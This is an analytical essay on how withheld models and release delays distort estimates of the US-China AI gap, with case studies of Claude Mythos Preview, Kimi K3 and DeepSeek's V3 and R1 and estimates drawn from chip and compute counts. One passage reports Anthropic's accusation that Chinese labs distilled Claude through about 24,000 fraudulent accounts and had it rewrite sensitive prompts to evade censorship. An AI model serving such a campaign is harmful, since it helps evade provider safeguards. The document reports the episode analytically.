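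The release record gives Buck some support. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex in February, GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April. A company that improves its public model every month or two is probably not withholding most of its progress.

US labs may still be holding back better models than the ones they have released. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argued that the incentive to hold models back will grow as they become useful for AI research, because a company that sells such a model also helps its competitors. Buck accepts that this could happen if one company gets well ahead and no longer fears being overtaken.

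### The olympiad model

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, with three former medallists grading each proof. In an announcement reproduced by Willison, Alexander Wei of OpenAI said the company would release GPT-5 soon, but nothing as good at mathematics for several months. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, later promised a "much better version" in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. He also said that public releases now have to be highly polished.

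The release delay can vary by subject. OpenAI's best results in mathematics in August 2025 were well ahead of GPT-5's, but its best results in other fields may not have been. An analyst who applies one typical delay to an overall score will miss this variation.

More recent mathematical results also came from unreleased models. In October 2026 the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model produced. In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, on quantum computing, which it had produced using a non-public Anthropic model. On 2 December Anthropic posted another internal model's solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics.

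These proofs put a latest possible date on a capability, since the model must have existed by the time it found the proof. They don't show how long the model's release was delayed. Unless Anthropic identifies the models, outsiders can't tell whether the same one produced all three proofs, or whether the company has since released it under a product name. Testing a Chinese model on the same theorems wouldn't reliably show when it reached the same capability, because the proofs are now public and may be in its training data.

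### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos is the best-dated case because Anthropic published a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks, even though it was not putting the model on general sale. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so the company held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use it widely. Staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026. In tests, Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for that reason, Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, for defensive use. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi considered it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from the public altogether.

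Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 puts at about 160 on the ECI, against an estimated 161 for Mythos Preview. Ordinary customers could therefore buy roughly the same general ability about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff first had it. The true delay may be a little shorter, since the 24 February version was early and may have been weaker than the model in the system card. The delay was longer for cyber capabilities because of Fable's safeguards.

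An analyst who read the system card lacked information for only six weeks. Anthropic could have kept the model secret for the full three and a half months, and a company that wanted to hide its lead would presumably have done so.

Frequent releases can also give the misleading impression that a lab's best model is public. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, its staff had been using a stronger model, Mythos, for more than seven weeks.

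### The pause on new releases

Anthropic may now hold its models back for longer. On 30 November 2026 it said it had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use (WORLD, 2026, *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models*). Since there is no fixed end date, nobody outside the company can say how much the pause will add to the delay.

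How withholding Anthropic's model affects the comparison with China depends on the other American companies. If OpenAI or Google soon releases something as good, the US delay will hardly change. If neither can, Chinese releases will seem to close in on the American frontier, as in the false catch-up above, because US progress has stopped only in public. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported the same day that Anthropic had also decided to delay training its next model. Unlike withholding a finished model, that delay slows the capability itself.

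### Delays caused by Washington

Governments can lengthen the delay too. Soon after Fable 5 launched in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Anthropic (2026) describes the two, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as configurations of one model. The company responded by shutting off access for everyone (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*). Fable 5 came back on 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 fifteen days later (Cain, 2026, *China has subverted the AI race*).

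On the tests where K3 equals Fable 5, the public lag is 37 days from Fable's launch, or 15 from its return. The export order accounts for the entire 22-day difference, and it had no effect on what either company could build. Duncan reports in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that officials delayed the public release of the latest American models by several weeks in all because they worried that hackers would use them.

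A few weeks is a small correction, but the order may have a longer-lasting effect. Axios suggested that American companies might hesitate to show their most capable models for fear of further intervention. In August, the White House also discussed with the companies a voluntary 30-day government review before release, which could delay each release by up to a month.

### Kimi K3 with the correction

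scaling01 thinks K3 seemed to have caught up because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models while the rules for releasing them were unclear. The dates allow a rough check of this.

On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where K3 ranked just above Opus 4.8, K3's public lag was about a month and a half. But Mythos Preview was about as strong as Fable 5 on the ECI, so it would probably have beaten K3 on the Artificial Analysis index as well. In that case, an American company had a model at K3's level by 7 April at the latest, and perhaps by 24 February, which is 3.3 to 4.7 months before K3's release. If Moonshot had held K3 for a month before releasing it, the internal lag would be 2.3 to 3.7 months. It could be longer if another American model had reached that level earlier.

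K3's lag on the ECI is longer, at 4.4 to 5.3 months, because it scores between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in February and March. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos between those two releases, so counting Mythos barely changes this lag. The lag still needs a correction for the unknown time OpenAI held its own models before releasing them.

Withheld models therefore help explain why K3 seemed only weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index, as scaling01 argues, but they can't explain the ECI result. The public lags on the two indexes differ by three or four months, and much of that difference disappears if Mythos is counted from the date Anthropic first had it.

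### Do Chinese companies release faster?

Evidence about Chinese release delays is scarcer and mostly indirect. scaling01 writes that American laboratories test their models for safety much more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the gap. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release models quickly, since a model that trails the frontier soon loses its appeal and an open-weight model attracts users only after release.

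The release schedules of Moonshot and Z.ai leave limited room for long delays between finishing a model and releasing it. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, K2.5 in January, K2.6 in April and K3 in July, at intervals of just under three months. Each of the first three scored higher on the ECI than its predecessor. If Moonshot had held every model back for more than three months, it would have had to finish each successor before releasing the current model. Z.ai moved even faster in early 2026, with less than two months between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 and between GLM-5 and GLM-5.1.

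Anthropic released models regularly while holding back a better one, Mythos, and a Chinese company could do the same. Regular releases are therefore limited evidence that a company releases its best models quickly. No source gives the date when a leading Chinese model first worked internally, so the estimate of about one month between that date and release is a guess based on incentives and schedules.

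Several security specialists suspect that China has better models than it has released. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, warned in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that the Chinese may well have "things privately that are really, really good". Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China operates unreleased models, and that Alibaba and Tencent work under considerable government oversight. Neither names a model or gives a score, so their remarks are more a reason to look for withheld models than evidence of how good those models are.

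Perez concludes that the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest, but withheld Chinese models could only make it smaller.

In an extreme case, Chinese agents could steal an unreleased American model. China's internal lag for that level of capability would then shrink to the time between the model's completion and the theft. The public lag would not change until someone in China released a model with that level of capability. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney describe unreleased models as the real frontier of American AI and urge the government to help protect them.

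### China's draft export controls

Beijing may soon lengthen the delay before Chinese labs release their models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

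If licences took two months, the Chinese delay might rise from one month to three, and the public lag from eight to ten. With a US delay of four months, the internal lag would still be 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 months. American analysts might attribute the longer public lag to export controls on chips, when slow licensing by Chinese officials had caused it.

The effect will probably be smaller than that. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. A Chinese company could also put a new model online at once and publish the weights when it received a licence, so foreigners could still test the model on its first day. But until the company published the weights, CAISI could not use its private tests without sending the questions to the company's servers.

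### How much of the error comes from each side

The public lag for early 2026 was four to eight months, depending on the method. A reasonable range for the US release delay is one to five months. The low end reflects Buck's view that companies now release quickly, and the high end is slightly longer than the delay for Mythos. For China, a delay of zero to two months seems plausible. These ranges are judgements, and the Chinese one has the least evidence behind it.

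These estimates allow an internal lag as short as 3 months (4 + 1 − 2) or as long as 13 (8 + 5 − 0). Of that ten-month range, four months come from measuring the public lag, four from the US delay and two from the Chinese delay. Unreleased American models therefore add about twice as much uncertainty as unreleased Chinese ones, but no more than the disagreements over benchmarks and methods. The internal lag is probably somewhat longer than the public lag, because American companies seem to wait longer than Chinese ones to release their models.

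If Anthropic's pause lasted and its American rivals failed to catch up, the US delay could reach nine months. The internal lag would then range from three to 17 months, and the US delay would account for more than half of that range.

A model built for the Chinese security services would fall outside all these ranges. Nobody would release it, so there would be no release delay to subtract, and an analyst who knew everything about the American laboratories would still not know it existed.

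## Interpreting DeepSeek's V3 and R1 releases

DeepSeek, a company of about 150 people that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released V3 and R1 within a month of each other in the winter of 2024–25. Investors, officials and rival companies drew very different conclusions from them. Enough information has since come out to check what each group was missing, and how much of it was blue data.

### What DeepSeek released

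The first model, V3, appeared in late December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts that makes a large model cheaper to train and run. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It puts the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This excludes the company's earlier research and experiments, a qualification that people often dropped when they repeated the figure as "$6 million". DeepSeek also claimed that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

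R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1 the previous September. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, mainly through reinforcement learning. It had the model attempt each problem 16 times, checked the final answers against a known solution, and adjusted the weights to make successful attempts more likely. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained only this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

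The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Benchmark | V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 16.0 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 42.0 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 45.3 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual knowledge) | 24.9 | 28.4 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

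### How markets and officials reacted

Investors paid little attention to V3's cost for a month after its release. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17%, wiping out $589 billion of its market value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. No company had ever lost so much market value in a day. Investors reasoned that the industry might need far fewer chips if a small Chinese company could match American models for $6 million.

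Days after announcing a privately funded $500 billion AI building programme, President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Meyer (2025) thought his administration looked as blindsided as the investors. The next day the White House said the National Security Council was looking into DeepSeek, and the Navy warned its members not to use it "in any capacity", as TechNode (2025) reported. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought DeepSeek might have stolen intellectual property, according to Reuters' *White House evaluates effect of China AI app DeepSeek on national security*.

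### What officials had already heard

Some officials had less reason to be surprised than the investors. At a Washington conference in June 2025, Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, said her team had briefed senior officials, including some from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The company told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek caught the world's attention five months later, The Washington Times (2025) reports.

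So these officials had blue data about an unreleased model, and OpenAI's estimate turned out to be about right. But they did not know who would catch up. Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected a Chinese company to be the first to reproduce its reasoning breakthrough. An official who hears about a lead over "the competition" can't work out China's position without knowing what Chinese companies are doing. Staff turnover may have made things worse, because the briefing took place under President Biden and R1 came out on the day Trump took office.

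This is one person's account, and Mulligan's job gives her a reason to emphasise a close Chinese rival, because such a rival strengthens the case for the government to work with OpenAI. DeepSeek may not have been the first to catch up. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, point out that Google released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, and that this model beat R1 on the three benchmarks Google reported.

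Some of the missing data on the Chinese side was public. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, lists Chinese press profiles of the company from 2023 and a scheme in Hangzhou, its home city, that reimbursed AI developers for up to $34 million of computing a year. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. The article recommends regular net assessments of technology that draw on private companies' knowledge. It says intelligence analysts must clear onerous hurdles before they can contact American companies.

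### Four questions

People who argued about "DeepSeek" that week were often answering different questions. Each depended on a different fact.

| Question | Fact that would settle it | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| How close was DeepSeek? | When American companies first had equally good models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Was it unusually cheap? | What comparable American models cost to train | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
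| Was it independent work? | Whether DeepSeek trained on American models' answers | OpenAI and Anthropic, in their usage logs, and DeepSeek |
| Had export controls failed? | Which chips DeepSeek had, and how it got them | DeepSeek, Nvidia, and resellers abroad |

### How close was DeepSeek?

R1 and o1 were practically level in mathematics. The difference of 0.6 points on AIME is less than a fifth of one problem. o1 was clearly better at factual knowledge and code editing. DeepSeek could not easily access o1 from mainland China, so it copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and the two companies may have tested their models differently. Independent testers could have fixed this by testing both models the same way, which would not have required any lab's secrets.

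The lag in months is harder to settle. DeepSeek compared R1 with a version of o1 dated 17 December 2024, about a month before R1's release. OpenAI had released the first preview of o1 four months before R1, and Q*, o1's possibly much weaker forerunner, existed 14 months before R1. R1's release could therefore support a lag of one, four or 14 months, and only OpenAI knew when it first had a model as good as R1.

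Outsiders knew that OpenAI had a better model because it had announced o3 a month before R1 came out. Patel and colleagues considered o3 significantly more capable than R1, so anyone who concluded from R1 that China had caught up was overlooking that announcement.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, that V3 was close to the performance of American models seven to 10 months older. He was counting from the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a date that only Anthropic knew. But he also wrote that Sonnet was still notably ahead of V3. If so, V3 had not yet matched a model that old, and the true lag was longer than seven to 10 months. DeepSeek's own scores give some support to his claim that Sonnet was ahead in software engineering and science, but contradict it in mathematics.

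Other people in the industry gave very different figures. An American AI executive told the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) that some colleagues claimed the US lead was 18 months, but that it was really closer to three. The committee didn't name the executive, so readers can't tell whether the speaker knew about unreleased models or had a policy to promote.

### Was it unusually cheap?

Outsiders could partly check the training compute DeepSeek reported. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs to predict that a model like V3 would need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million. This makes the figure plausible but doesn't prove it, because outsiders can verify V3's size from the published weights but not how many tokens it was trained on.

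The larger problem was that people compared the $5.6 million cost of one training run with the billions that whole companies spent. Patel and colleagues, who sell research on the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H800, in servers that cost about $1.6 billion. By that estimate, V3's training run used about 4% of the chips.

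Amodei argued that V3's cost was roughly what anyone familiar with the industry should have expected. He reasoned as follows:

1. Better methods and hardware reduce the cost of training a model of a given quality. He guessed that the cost falls to about a quarter each year, so by early 2025 a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a third to a quarter as much as Sonnet did.
2. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet. He treated this as another factor of two, because a weaker model is cheaper to train.
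3. An ordinary company following the trend should therefore have been able to train V3 for a sixth to an eighth of Sonnet's cost.
4. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so V3 was on the trend at best.

The conclusion depends on Sonnet's exact cost, which Amodei refused to give. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the trend predicts $3.8 million to $5 million for V3, and DeepSeek spent slightly more than expected. If Sonnet cost $50 million, the trend predicts $6.3 million to $8.3 million, and DeepSeek did better than expected. The conclusion also depends on how fast costs decline, and Amodei called his rate a guess. In a 2020 paper, his former team estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate, if Sonnet cost $30 million, the predicted cost of V3 is about $8.9 million, and DeepSeek would have spent over a third less than that.

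V3 was not hundreds of times cheaper than its American equivalents under any of these assumptions, although the comparison with billions implied that it was. Even if Sonnet cost $50 million, that is only nine times as much as V3. Amodei's main point therefore holds, but his statement that V3 was "probably not even" on the trend depends on numbers he did not disclose.

He had clear interests in the matter. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and raises money from investors who might have wondered why it needed so much, and he had publicly argued for tighter chip controls a few weeks earlier. But he praised DeepSeek's engineering as innovative and revealed a little about Anthropic's costs. Outsiders could hardly have tested his argument without that information.

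DeepSeek left R1's training cost out of the original paper, and Patel and colleagues suspected that the company was hiding how many chips it had. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, based on 147,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s. That covers R1, R1-Zero and some of the training data, but not the money already spent on V3. If the figure is right, the final training was small enough that DeepSeek had little to hide, though the figure excludes the preparatory experiments. The low cost also fits Amodei's view that the reasoning stage was still very cheap for everyone, so several companies could make big gains at once.

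### A Bayesian example

A cost of $5.6 million is strong evidence of a breakthrough only if a company without one would rarely report a cost that low. Suppose, for illustration, that two analysts start with a probability of 0.2 that DeepSeek has made an efficiency breakthrough well ahead of the industry's trend. Both think that a company with such a breakthrough would report a cost this low with probability 0.6. They disagree only about *q*, the probability that a company without a breakthrough would report it. The first thinks training costs are flat and sets *q* at 0.05. The second knows they are falling fast and sets *q* at 0.5.

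By Bayes' rule, the probability of a breakthrough after hearing the cost is

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × *q*).

For the first analyst this is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75, and for the second it is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.40) = 0.23. The first analyst becomes fairly confident that DeepSeek has found something remarkable, while the second barely changes their mind. Testing V3 more thoroughly wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about what it can do.

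The second analyst has better blue data, but most of it could come from public sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, scored higher on almost every benchmark, and cost customers about a tenth as much. Prices are an imperfect guide to training costs, since companies can change their profit margins. Still, an outsider who had followed prices might have set *q* at 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.33, much closer to the second analyst's answer than to the first's.

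The first analyst should also have considered that DeepSeek might be understating its costs. If that raised *q* to 0.2, the probability of a breakthrough would fall from 0.75 to 0.43, even with no new information about American companies.

### Was it independent work?

Distillation can save a developer a great deal of work. The developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, and can also have the stronger model grade its own model's answers and use the grades in reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones. DeepSeek did this openly with R1, using about 800,000 examples to train smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had published. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

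OpenAI claimed in early 2025 that DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. The Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that other experts thought this would be hard to prove. The House Select Committee on the CCP nevertheless called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The committee exists to investigate the Chinese Communist Party, and it used its findings to recommend wider export controls.

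DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The company told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says DeepSeek did not include them intentionally. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so outsiders could not check these claims.

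One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure either. But he told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) that other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's method and got good results, so DeepSeek probably hadn't needed OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek would also have struggled to copy o1's reasoning directly, because OpenAI showed users only the final answer. The charge is therefore less likely to be true of R1's reasoning, but DeepSeek could still have used American models in other parts of its training.

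### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It said the three had got around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, often through resellers that spread the requests over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' traffic.

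MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the roughly 16 million exchanges, and Moonshot, which later released Kimi K3, for more than 3.4 million. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000, or about 1%. That many can still be useful for training, since DeepSeek trained R1's smaller models on only about five times as many examples. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against a list of criteria, and rewrite politically sensitive questions so that they would get past censorship.

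Distillation shows up in patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, identical timing and thousands of near-copies of one prompt. A single request isn't enough evidence, because a customer might send the same one for ordinary reasons. Anthropic says that technical details of the requests led it to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Only the company that runs the model can see all this, so Anthropic could learn more about a Chinese laboratory's distillation from its own servers than an intelligence agency could by watching the laboratory for months.

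This also means outsiders have to take much of the accusation on trust. Anthropic published totals and descriptions, not the logs, though it said other companies had seen the same actors in some cases. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. In the same post, it argued that much of China's progress depends on American models, so people are wrong to treat that progress as proof that export controls don't work. Lichtenberg (2026) described the accusation as part of a long-running dispute over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

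It is hard to find a public reply to these charges from any of the three companies. DeepSeek's statement to the *Nature* reviewers came five months earlier and concerned OpenAI's models, so it doesn't answer the charges. Anthropic did not link the DeepSeek campaign to V3 or R1, or say when it took place. The accusation therefore makes it more believable that DeepSeek distilled American models at some point, but adds little evidence about the two releases that caused the panic.

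Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) attributes China's small gap with the US in AI to talented staff, loopholes in the chip controls and distillation, but doesn't estimate their relative importance. By then the White House had issued a memo on distillation, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against it. How much each factor contributed matters for forecasting, because a company that mostly does its own research could eventually overtake its rivals, whereas one that depends on distillation would slow down if it lost access to their models. It also can't distil a model it can't access, so keeping an American model private for longer also delays the copying.

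### Had export controls failed?

The United States barred sales of Nvidia's H100 to China in 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, with the same computing power but slower connections between chips, and Washington barred those sales too in October 2023. DeepSeek says it trained V3 and R1 on H800s. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered them before the ban, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. If both companies' accounts are accurate, DeepSeek trained both models on chips it had bought legally.

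DeepSeek may have had other chips. Patel and colleagues believed it had access to about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and a growing number of H20s, a weaker chip that was still legal at the time. Amodei pointed out that any H100s must have been smuggled. The White House and the FBI reportedly looked into whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third parties in Singapore. The House committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of "currently restricted" chips, but that phrase also covers H800s that were legal when DeepSeek bought them.

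Even a full inventory would not have ended the argument, because people disagreed about what the controls were for. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Amodei replied that the controls were meant to stop China from getting the millions of chips he expected the best models of 2026 and 2027 to need, not to keep out a few tens of thousands. On that view, a model trained on 2,048 chips was hardly a test of the policy.

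*DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025) reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, divided commentators into two camps. The "downplayers" thought DeepSeek had a hidden supply of advanced chips, so computing power still mattered and the export controls were worth keeping. The "hypers" thought DeepSeek had innovated its way around the chip shortage, evaded the controls, or both, so the controls were a mistake. Either camp could have cited a secret stock of H100s as evidence, the downplayers to argue that DeepSeek needed the best chips and the hypers to argue that it could get them despite the controls.

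Nvidia had more money at stake than anyone. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reported that the company praised R1 as an "excellent AI advancement" on the day its shares collapsed. Nvidia also described DeepSeek's work as fully compliant with export controls, and a finding of smuggling could have led to stricter rules on Nvidia's sales to China. DeepSeek had its own reasons to talk about efficiency and legal chips, regardless of which chips it had.

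### Where American secrets mattered

Investigators could have answered the factual part of the chip question from shipping records, resellers' accounts and intelligence on Chinese data centres. Knowing what OpenAI had built would not have helped them. Better tests would have shown where V3 and R1 were strong and weak, and anyone could have run them because DeepSeek had published the weights.

The other answers required information that American companies had not disclosed, but little of it concerned unreleased models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been on sale for months, but outsiders didn't know what it had cost Anthropic. Distillation leaves traces in the logs of released models. The internal lag depends on when OpenAI first had a model as good as R1, but OpenAI could have given officials that date without letting anyone see the model.

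Secret research mattered more for judging whether DeepSeek's methods were new. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company said it was the first to show that FP8, a low-precision number format that saves memory and time, works for training an extremely large model. Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American laboratories had trained with FP8 "for some time". Both claims could be true if the American work was unpublished. Patel and colleagues also wrote that many leading American laboratories had taken notice of DeepSeek's method, published in May 2024, for reducing the memory a model needs during long conversations. An engineer from one of those laboratories could have told officials within an hour which of the two methods was new to American laboratories.

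## Estimating Chinese AI from chips, money and published work

An analyst who doesn't know what American labs are holding back could try to assess Chinese AI without that information, by counting the chips and money that go into Chinese models and studying what Chinese developers publish. There is a precedent in the satellite photographs that ended belief in a missile gap in 1961, since counting Soviet launchers required no data about American forces. This approach answers some questions about AI well, but estimating capability from chips requires a conversion rate, which usually comes from American models.

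### Chips

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies make good ones, so chips are easier to trace than most inputs. Chinese developers can buy some foreign chips legally. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025. They can also buy Chinese chips, mainly from Huawei. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance per chip, and calculate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

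The rest is harder to count. Grunewald thinks smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's computing power for AI. One disputed case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The 50,000 disputed chips outnumber all the H200s China has imported under licence.

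Customs records give another estimate of smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the roughly $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed paid, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 95,000 chips. This estimate is rough because not every server holds AI chips and two countries' trade figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling.

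### Data centres and spending

Large data centres are hard to hide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment and about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Satellite images don't show who is using the chips, or whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Images of China also miss chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia.

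Power can still help to check where chips have gone. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. It seems unlikely that all the servers stayed in Thailand.

Spending is less informative. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, estimates with low confidence that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research. Government-backed investment funds may have put about $17 billion a year into AI companies between 2013 and 2023, but the study behind that figure counted 9,623 firms as AI companies, while another dataset covers only 2,100. An analyst who followed state money might also have overlooked DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund.

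### What Chinese developers publish

Recorded Future also counted papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Tsinghua University had 643 between 2021 and 2024, and its staff and graduates founded Moonshot, MiniMax and the company now called Z.ai. Such counts help show where China's researchers train, but not which company is about to release a strong model.

One good technical report can be more useful than hundreds of conference papers. DeepSeek's report on V3, for example, gives enough detail for outsiders to estimate how much computing power training the model took.

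Chinese developers also describe their own position. DeepSeek and Z.ai rated their recent models more highly than CAISI did, while Moonshot admitted that K3 trailed the leading American models overall. These companies want customers, so their admissions of weakness are more believable than their claims to have nearly caught up. Moonshot also expected to release major models half as often without overseas chips. This too is an admission of weakness, but a company that wants looser export rules has a reason to emphasise its dependence on those chips.

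All three companies compared themselves with released American models. They know what they are holding back, but they presumably know no more than other outsiders about OpenAI's or Anthropic's unreleased models. Their estimates therefore need the same correction for release delays as CAISI's.

### From chips to training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. An analyst who knows the chips can estimate it with a simple formula:

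training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × training time

Suppose that the 50,000 Megaspeed chips really did reach China, that all were as fast as Nvidia's H100, and that one company used them together for 90 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a common 16-bit number format, and large training runs often achieve about 35% of the peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

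50,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

If the chips ran at 25% to 45% of their peak for 60 to 120 days, the total would be about 0.6 to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, a range of nearly a factor of four. The uncertainty about the chips themselves is larger, because China could have anywhere from zero to 50,000 of them, and smugglers might have sold them to dozens of buyers who never connected them.

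Analysts can estimate a published model's training compute more accurately from its parameter count and the amount of text it trained on. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's reported chip-hours give the same answer if the chips achieved about a third of their 16-bit peak, which is ordinary, but both estimates rely on figures from DeepSeek.

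### From compute to months

The writer Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times as much total computing power as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one.

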